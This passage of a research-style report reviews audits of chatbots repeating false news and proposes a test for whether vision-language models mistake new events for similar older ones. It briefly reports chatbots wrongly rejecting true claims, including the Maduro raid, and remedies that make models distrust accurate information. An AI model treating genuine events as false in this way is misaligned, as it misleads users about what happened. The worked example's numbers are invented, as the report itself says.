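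NewsGuard blames web search, saying chatbots now draw on unreliable websites, some of which propagandists set up for chatbots to find. This is plausible, but Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that over that year developers both gave chatbots access to the web and made them answer more questions. To separate the effects of these changes, NewsGuard would have had to test the same chatbots with search turned off.

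The apparent size of the trade-off also depends on which months are compared. In July 2025, chatbots rarely declined to answer, yet they repeated only slightly more falsehoods than in August 2024, so comparing those two months would have made the trade-off look small. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the figure at just over 28% for January 2026, between the July and August 2025 results. That audit covered 11 chatbots but only 10 false claims, so a few unusually persuasive claims could change the result considerably.

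A later test had more favorable results. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to ask six popular chatbots, all with web access, 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. For each story, one question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

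The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR was fairly strict and didn't count an answer as a success if it repeated a false story and added a warning later. The chatbots failed less often than traditional search engines, which NPR counted as failing when all the relevant links on the first page repeated the false story. AI summaries above search results did worse than both.

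So web access doesn't have to make a chatbot repeat false claims. But NPR's result doesn't show that chatbots have improved since NewsGuard's audits, because the questions, chatbots and scoring were different. It also doesn't show what effect search had, since every chatbot could search. The quality of the available sources probably matters a great deal. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools are less accurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. That is often the case just after an event.

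NewsGuard and NPR asked only about false claims, so their tests didn't measure how often chatbots reject true ones, as ChatGPT did with the Maduro raid.

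## How could this tendency be measured in images and video?

No published test seems to pair pictures of new events with older events they resemble and count how often models name the older one. The design below is an untested proposal, and the numbers in its worked example are invented.

### The closest existing test

*Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this tendency. It tests whether 36 models notice edits to famous pictures, such as historical photographs and film stills. Of the 1,507 edited pictures, 1,359 each contradict a single fact. For example, one puts George Orwell, who died in 1950, at the 1986 World Cup final. The other 148 serve as controls because their edits contradict no facts, such as replacing one unnamed bystander with another. The test also includes 474 unedited originals, so a model can't score well by calling every famous picture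 a fake.

In some pictures, the researchers replaced a public figure's face with a synthetic one. When asked who was in the picture, six models named the original public figure at least half the time, and the worst did so 72.7% of the time. Failure to distinguish the faces doesn't fully explain this. When Kimi-K3 saw only the faces, it could tell the synthetic face from the original in 55 of 119 cases, but it still judged the whole photograph authentic in 64% of those 55.

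The researchers also cropped some pictures to remove the familiar composition while keeping the edited part. Kimi-K2.6 detected 28% of these forgeries in the full pictures and 30% when a caption gave the true event and date. It detected 63% when given the cropped pictures with the same captions. Its accuracy on genuine pictures stayed at about 90%, so it wasn't simply labeling more pictures of both kinds as forged.

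Recognizing a scene can therefore stop a model from using a detail it can detect. But an edited photograph of the Yalta Conference still shows Yalta, so a model that names Yalta has identified the event correctly, whereas a model that anchors gets the event wrong. The captions also named the event the model had already recognized, while a true caption on a picture of a new event would contradict the model's first guess. That contradiction might make the caption more useful, or it might lead the model to disregard it.

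### Pictures a test could use

The most recent suitable pictures come from *MIC* (Zeng, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for spotting AI-edited details in news pictures. To test it on recent news, the researchers collected pictures of 25 events from 2026 and made an edited copy of each. Only the originals would be useful here. Some show events that clearly resemble earlier ones. For example, one shows the rocket for NASA's Artemis II mission leaving its assembly building, as the Artemis I rocket did in 2022. Some captions also give the date, such as the one for a protest outside the Scottish Parliament on March 21, 2026. The study's main collection is much larger, but its New York Times pictures date from 2010 to 2021, so it could supply only the old events.

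Plebe, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models*, collected 500 items from PolitiFact, half true and half false, each with a picture. They wanted news their models hadn't seen in training, and most of the items date from after mid-2024. But PolitiFact rates the claims, not the pictures, and a false claim may have no real event behind it. Someone would have to trace each picture to find out what it shows.

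Several other collections cover 2024 and 2025. Fu and colleagues' 28,500 images run to May 2025, and *When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge* (2025) contains 9,422 items on news and other subjects since 2024. *Selection-Based Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes 305 questions about news agencies' pictures of events in 2025. *MMKU-Bench* (2026) separates facts that have changed from knowledge that is new since a model's cutoff. None of these collections lists a look-alike for each picture.

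Misinformation researchers also have collections of genuine pictures with misleading captions, called out-of-context images. *COVE* (Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych, 2025) used 624 pictures that fact-checkers had investigated, many from India and Ethiopia. Each has the false caption that circulated with it and an accurate one, which GPT-4 wrote from the fact-checkers' findings. Another collection, NewsCLIPpings, has about 85,000 picture-caption pairs, half of them deliberately mismatched using measures of similarity. Both collections would help test whether a model accepts a false caption on an old picture, but their pictures are too old to show new events.

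Look-alikes are easiest to find for recurring events. *HistoryBankQA* (2025) describes a way to use Wikipedia to link one edition of an event to an earlier one, such as the 2011 Cricket World Cup to the 2007 one. For famines, fires and attacks, people would have to choose the look-alikes themselves.

### Matching each new picture with an old event

Each item in the test would need four things:

1. A picture of an event that happened after the model's cutoff.
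2. The name of one look-alike event from before the cutoff.
3. A control picture of another new event of the same kind, without the particular resemblance.
4. A genuine picture of the look-alike event.

For a model whose training data ends in late 2025, the new picture might show London's "Unite the Kingdom" march of May 2026, and the similar past event could be the march of September 2025. The control could be a picture of a 2026 march in another city, with different flags and buildings.

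The researcher has to name the look-alike before any model sees the picture. Otherwise, almost any wrong answer could count as anchoring, because most crowds look a bit like some earlier crowd. It would also help if two people chose look-alikes separately and the researcher kept only the pairs they agreed on.

The model must also have learned about the look-alike, which a few text questions can establish. A model that has no information about the September 2025 march can't mistake another march for it. The picture of the old event should be obscure, because a model may have memorized a famous photograph together with its caption, so recognizing the photograph wouldn't show that it can recognize the event. The researcher should also remove pictures that contain a visible date or could come from almost any year, as Zhou and colleagues did.

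The question should be open and neutral, such as "What event does this picture show, and when did it happen?" A multiple-choice question would give away the new event's name and could make the model look better informed than it is. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots about the same day's BBC reports in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026). The best got over 90% right on multiple-choice questions, but scores were 11–13% lower when the chatbots had to write their own answers.

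The test should use several wordings of the question, because small differences in wording can greatly change a model's accuracy. Tahmasebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Cross-modal Entity Consistency in News using Vision-language Models*, asked models whether news pictures showed particular people, places and events. InstructBLIP's accuracy on events was 59% with one wording and 87% with another.

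Each answer then falls into one of four groups: the correct event, the look-alike, another wrong answer, or a statement declining to name an event. "A protest in London" alone is too vague to count as naming the look-alike, but adding "September 2025" makes it specific enough.

### Changing the caption and the search

To find out why a model answered wrongly when shown only a picture, the researcher would need to show it the same picture again in a new conversation, changing one thing at a time.

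| What the model receives | What a comparison with the picture alone shows |
|---|---|
| Picture and a true caption with the date | Whether the model uses correct information when it has it |
| Picture and a false caption naming an unrelated event | Whether the model follows captions regardless of the picture |
| Picture alone, with search on | Whether search finds the new event or leads back to the old one |
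| True caption without the picture | Whether the model denies the event even when no picture misleads it |

Search stays off in every condition except the one that tests it, and today's date stays the same throughout.

When the model sees only the picture, it may name the look-alike because its training data included nothing closer. If it switches to the new event once a true caption is added, it had lacked information, but if it still names the old one, its memory has overridden the caption. The condition without a picture helps explain this second error. If the model also rejects the caption on its own, it probably treats the event itself as unlikely. If it accepts the caption, the picture more likely misled it.

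The false caption should name an event other than the look-alike. Suppose the caption on the London picture names a march in Manchester in 2019. A model that answers "Manchester" has followed the caption, and one that answers "London, September 2025" has relied on memory or the picture. If the caption had named the September 2025 march, the answer "London, September 2025" could have come from the caption, memory or the picture.

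Researchers should test search as a separate condition because it can lead the model to either the new event or the familiar past one. They should save the search terms and results along with the answers.

Turning the search tool off is safer than telling the model not to use it. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) tested whether four models already recognized an obscure optical illusion. The researchers told the models not to search, and included three famous illusions to check that the models could recognize one at all. They used the commercial models through a developer interface because their chat accounts contained earlier conversations about the illusion. A tester's earlier chats about the London march could spoil a test in the same way.

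The cropping method from Bao and colleagues could identify which parts of an image lead the model to name the old event. For example, a picture of the new march might contain a banner that didn't appear at the old one. If the model names the old march when given the whole picture but not when given a crop around the banner, the familiar scene is probably causing the mistake. A crop of the same size without the banner would show how much of the change comes from giving the model less of the picture.

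### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher tests a model on 200 new pictures, with no captions and with search turned off. The model is right or declines to guess in 130 cases, names the look-alike in 42, and gives some other wrong answer in 28. When the researcher shows it 200 control pictures, it names the paired look-alike eight times. When the researcher repeats the 200 new pictures with true captions, the model still names the look-alike in six cases.

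| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike rate | 42 / 200 | 21% |
| Look-alike share of errors | 42 / (42 + 28) | 60% |
| Same name given to controls | 8 / 200 | 4% |
| Excess over controls | 21% − 4% | 17 points |
| Look-alike rate with a true caption | 6 / 200 | 3% |

The rate and the share of errors measure different things. A cautious model might make only 12 errors in 200, ten of them involving the look-alike. Its rate would be just 5%, so users would seldom see the error, but its share would be 83%, meaning that when the model was wrong, it had usually mistaken the new event for the old one.

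The controls are needed to tell whether the resemblance matters, because a model might name one famous march whenever it sees a crowd with flags. The 17-point excess measures the effect of the particular resemblance. It understates the total amount of anchoring, because the eight answers on the control pictures also give a new event the name of an old one.

The margin of error on the excess is about 6 points either way:

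1.96 × √(0.21 × 0.79 / 200 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 200) ≈ 0.063

This assumes that each picture provides separate evidence, which wouldn't be true if many showed the same event. Suppose the 200 pictures in each set came from only 25 events, the number that Zeng and colleagues covered, with eight pictures of each. If answers about the same event had a correlation of 0.5, the margin would grow to about 13 points. It would be better to use one picture from each of 200 events.

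In the six cases that remain with a true caption, the model still gave the old event even though the caption named the right one. These are the clear conflicts between memory and context, and Longpre and colleagues' memorization ratio would count them as original answers. If all six are among the original 42, the caption corrected the other 36. Those 36 look more like gaps that the model filled with the nearest familiar event.

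### Better judgment or more reluctance?

A remedy could reduce the 21% just by making the model less likely to name any old event. The model would also fail to recognize old pictures, including recirculated images, for which the old name is correct. To detect this, the researcher needs the pictures of the look-alike events themselves.

Psychologists have the same problem in memory experiments, where people study a list of items and later pick them out from a mix of old and new items. Someone who answers "old" every time labels every old item correctly without showing any memory of them. Signal detection theory measures the ability to tell old items from new ones separately from the general willingness to answer "old".

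The theory assumes that each item produces some feeling of familiarity, which is stronger on average for old items. The person answers "old" whenever the feeling passes a threshold. In the version in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026), familiarity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on *d'*/2 for old items and −*d'*/2 for new ones, and the threshold is *c*.

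For the picture test, *H* is the share of old pictures that get the old event's name, and *F* is the share of new pictures that get it. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(80%) is 0.84 and *z*(21%) is −0.81. The assumptions then give:

*z*(*H*) = *d'*/2 − *c*

*z*(*F*) = −*d'*/2 − *c*

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *d'*, and adding them gives *c*:

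*d'* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))/2

A higher *d'* means the model is better at telling old events from new ones, and a higher *c* means it is less likely to give the old name. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same two formulas to measure whether language models act when they should.

Suppose the model in the worked example gives the old name to 80% of the old pictures and 21% of the new ones. The table compares two possible remedies.

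| | *H* | *F* | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 80% | 21% | 1.65 | −0.02 |
| Remedy A | 60% | 8% | 1.66 | 0.58 |
| Remedy B | 80% | 8% | 2.25 | 0.28 |

Both remedies cut the errors on new pictures from 21% to 8%, so they would score the same on a test with only new pictures. But Remedy A leaves *d'* almost unchanged and raises *c* from about 0 to 0.58. The model gives the old name less often but is no better at telling old pictures from new ones, and it now misses two in five of the old pictures. Remedy B does make the model better at telling them apart.

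This distinction can matter a great deal in existing fact-checking systems. Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych compared their system, COVE, with an earlier one, SNIFFER, on the 624 fact-checked pictures. One version of COVE judged 58% of captions correctly, and SNIFFER judged 56% correctly. But that version of COVE caught 83% of the false captions and wrongly rejected 67% of the accurate ones, while SNIFFER caught 26% and wrongly rejected 14%. If we count "false caption" as the positive answer, *d'* is 0.53 for COVE and 0.46 for SNIFFER, so both were poor at telling true captions from false ones. Their values of *c* were far apart, at −0.70 for COVE and 0.87 for SNIFFER.

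A remedy can make a model more skeptical but worse at telling true claims from false ones. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) had models rate the believability of true and false claims about events after their cutoff, on a scale from 1 to 7. When Gemini 2.5 Flash received a guide to the persuasion tactics in misinformation, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false ones didn't fall. When a reminder that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false was added to the guide, the model rated true claims higher and false ones lower than it had without any guide.

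If the model never gives the old name to a new picture, *F* is 0 and *z*(*F*) is minus infinity. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), a test of whether models can tell individual animals apart, avoids this by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. With 200 pictures, a count of 0 becomes 0.5/201, or about 0.25%. With 200 old and 200 new pictures, a *d'* of 1.65 also has a margin of about 0.3 either way, so a test this small could miss a modest improvement.

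The assumption that both bell curves have the same width may also be wrong for language models. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) measured the ratio of the two widths for models' judgments of whether answers were correct. The ratio was 0.52–0.63 for models trained to follow instructions, whereas equal widths would give 1. If the ratio were 0.6 in the picture test, a model that only became more reluctant to call pictures familiar could go from calling 21% of new pictures familiar to 8%, and from 80% of old ones to about 69%. Its *d'* would rise from 1.65 to about 1.9, wrongly suggesting that it had become better at telling old pictures from new ones.

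To guard against this, the researcher could ask the model how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that the picture shows the old event. Calculating *H* and *F* at many confidence thresholds would give a curve showing the trade-off between them. A remedy that only changes how readily the model reports the old event would move it along the same curve, while one that helps it tell the old event from new ones would raise the curve.

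Comparisons of *c* also require the same prompt throughout. In *Represented but misread* (2026), changing models' bias toward one answer mostly changed *c* and left *d'* roughly the same, as the theory predicts. But when a model was told how common each answer was, the size of the effect depended on the wording. For the trained version of Gemma 3 4B, a different wording nearly halved the effect. A prompt that mentions how many of the pictures are recent could therefore change *c* even if the model stays the same.

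### What could spoil the results

The model may already know some of the "new" events, since published cutoffs are unreliable. When van Adrichem and colleagues asked models for the latest edition of 18 recurring events, no model's answers pointed to a single year. The gap of a few months that Paleka and colleagues suggest may not be enough, so the researcher should also check each event separately by asking the model about it in text, with search off, and dropping it if the model knows something it couldn't have guessed. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses a similar check to look for modern information in models trained on historical text. It also points out that failing to recall later events means little unless the model can recall earlier ones, so the questions should include some events from before the cutoff.

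When search is on, the model may find the page where the researcher got the picture. *NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, 2026) studied how to work out when and where news pictures were taken when reverse image search finds nothing. It left one search-based system out of a comparison because that system would have returned the New York Times article that the picture came from. Finding the source page is a fair result in a test of how a chatbot performs for its users, but it doesn't show whether the model can identify an event. The researcher could run the test once with the source page available and once with it blocked. Using unpublished photographs by people at the event would also avoid the problem.

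A model that grades the answers may not know about the new event either. It should be given the correct answer and the name of the look-alike, so that it only has to compare texts. People should then check a sample of its grades. Bao and colleagues gave their grading model the recorded error in each picture and compared its grades with 206 human grades.

Scores that reward closeness to the right answer would hide this error. *GETReason* (Siingh, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that gives partial credit for a nearby place, a close date and an event description with a similar meaning. A model that mistook London's May 2026 march for the one in September 2025 would get full credit for the place and probably a high score for the description. Because a look-alike event is by definition similar to the right one, the test has to count answers that name it as a separate category.

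The pictures also go out of date. Most of Plebe and colleagues' items were new to the models they tested, but a model with a cutoff in June 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.1, could have learned about all of them, even the Artemis II launch of April 2026. Researchers would have to keep adding events and hold back some of the pictures. Old items would still be useful. If a company's next model has learned about an event and no longer confuses it with the look-alike, that suggests the earlier error came from missing knowledge. If the model still makes the error, it must have another problem, such as failing to use what it has learned. The comparison isn't perfect, since companies change many other things between versions.

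Some chatbots also decline to identify people from their faces, which can look like caution about the event. If 40 of the 130 harmless answers in the worked example were refusals of this kind, the look-alike rate among the remaining 160 pictures would be 26% instead of 21%. Including such refusals could therefore make a company with a stricter privacy rule look better in a comparison. The researcher should count them separately and, where possible, use pictures in which the event is recognizable without anyone's identity. This would exclude some of the most important cases, including portraits of starving children, unless the question makes clear that the model should name the event and not the person.

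### What changes with video

A chant, a reporter's voice or a speaker's accent might reveal where or when a clip was filmed, but someone can also put old sound on new footage. The researcher could show each clip in four forms: a single frame, several frames without sound, the full clip with sound, and a transcript alone. If the look-alike rate falls only when sound is present, the model needed the sound to identify the event. If the transcript alone lowers the rate just as much, the model may not have used the pictures.

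Several frames also give a model more chances to detect a decisive detail, such as the statue on Whitehall in the police video from London. But many systems process only a sample of the frames and can miss a detail that appears briefly. The researcher should record which frames the model received, because otherwise a model that never received the detail would look as if it had failed to use it.

Later parts of a clip can also contradict the model's first impression. The opening seconds might fit an old march, and a later shot might show something that didn't exist when that march took place. The researcher could ask the model to identify the event after five seconds, after 15 seconds and at the end. A second version of the clip would start with the later shot. If the model names the old event only when the familiar scene comes first, its first impression is influencing how it treats later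 evidence.

Longer clips bring a related problem because they may contain several similar events. *Event-STVG* (2026) asked models to find a particular moment in soccer footage, which sometimes included more than one event of the same kind. When the footage grew from one minute to ten, the share of moments found fell by 21 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 44 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and about 45 for Qwen 3.8 Max. Some of the new errors came from choosing another event of the same type, a mistake that became 13–20 points more common. This shows that a model can recognize what kind of event it is watching and still pick the wrong one. It isn't anchoring on a memory from training, though, because both events were in the video.

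A news compilation may mix new footage with old footage for comparison. No single event name would be right for the whole clip, so the test would have to ask about each part separately. *VNU-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can compare news videos about the same event from several outlets. With such videos, if a model identifies the event correctly in one outlet's video but names a similar past event for another's, researchers could look for the shots or words that led to the different answers.
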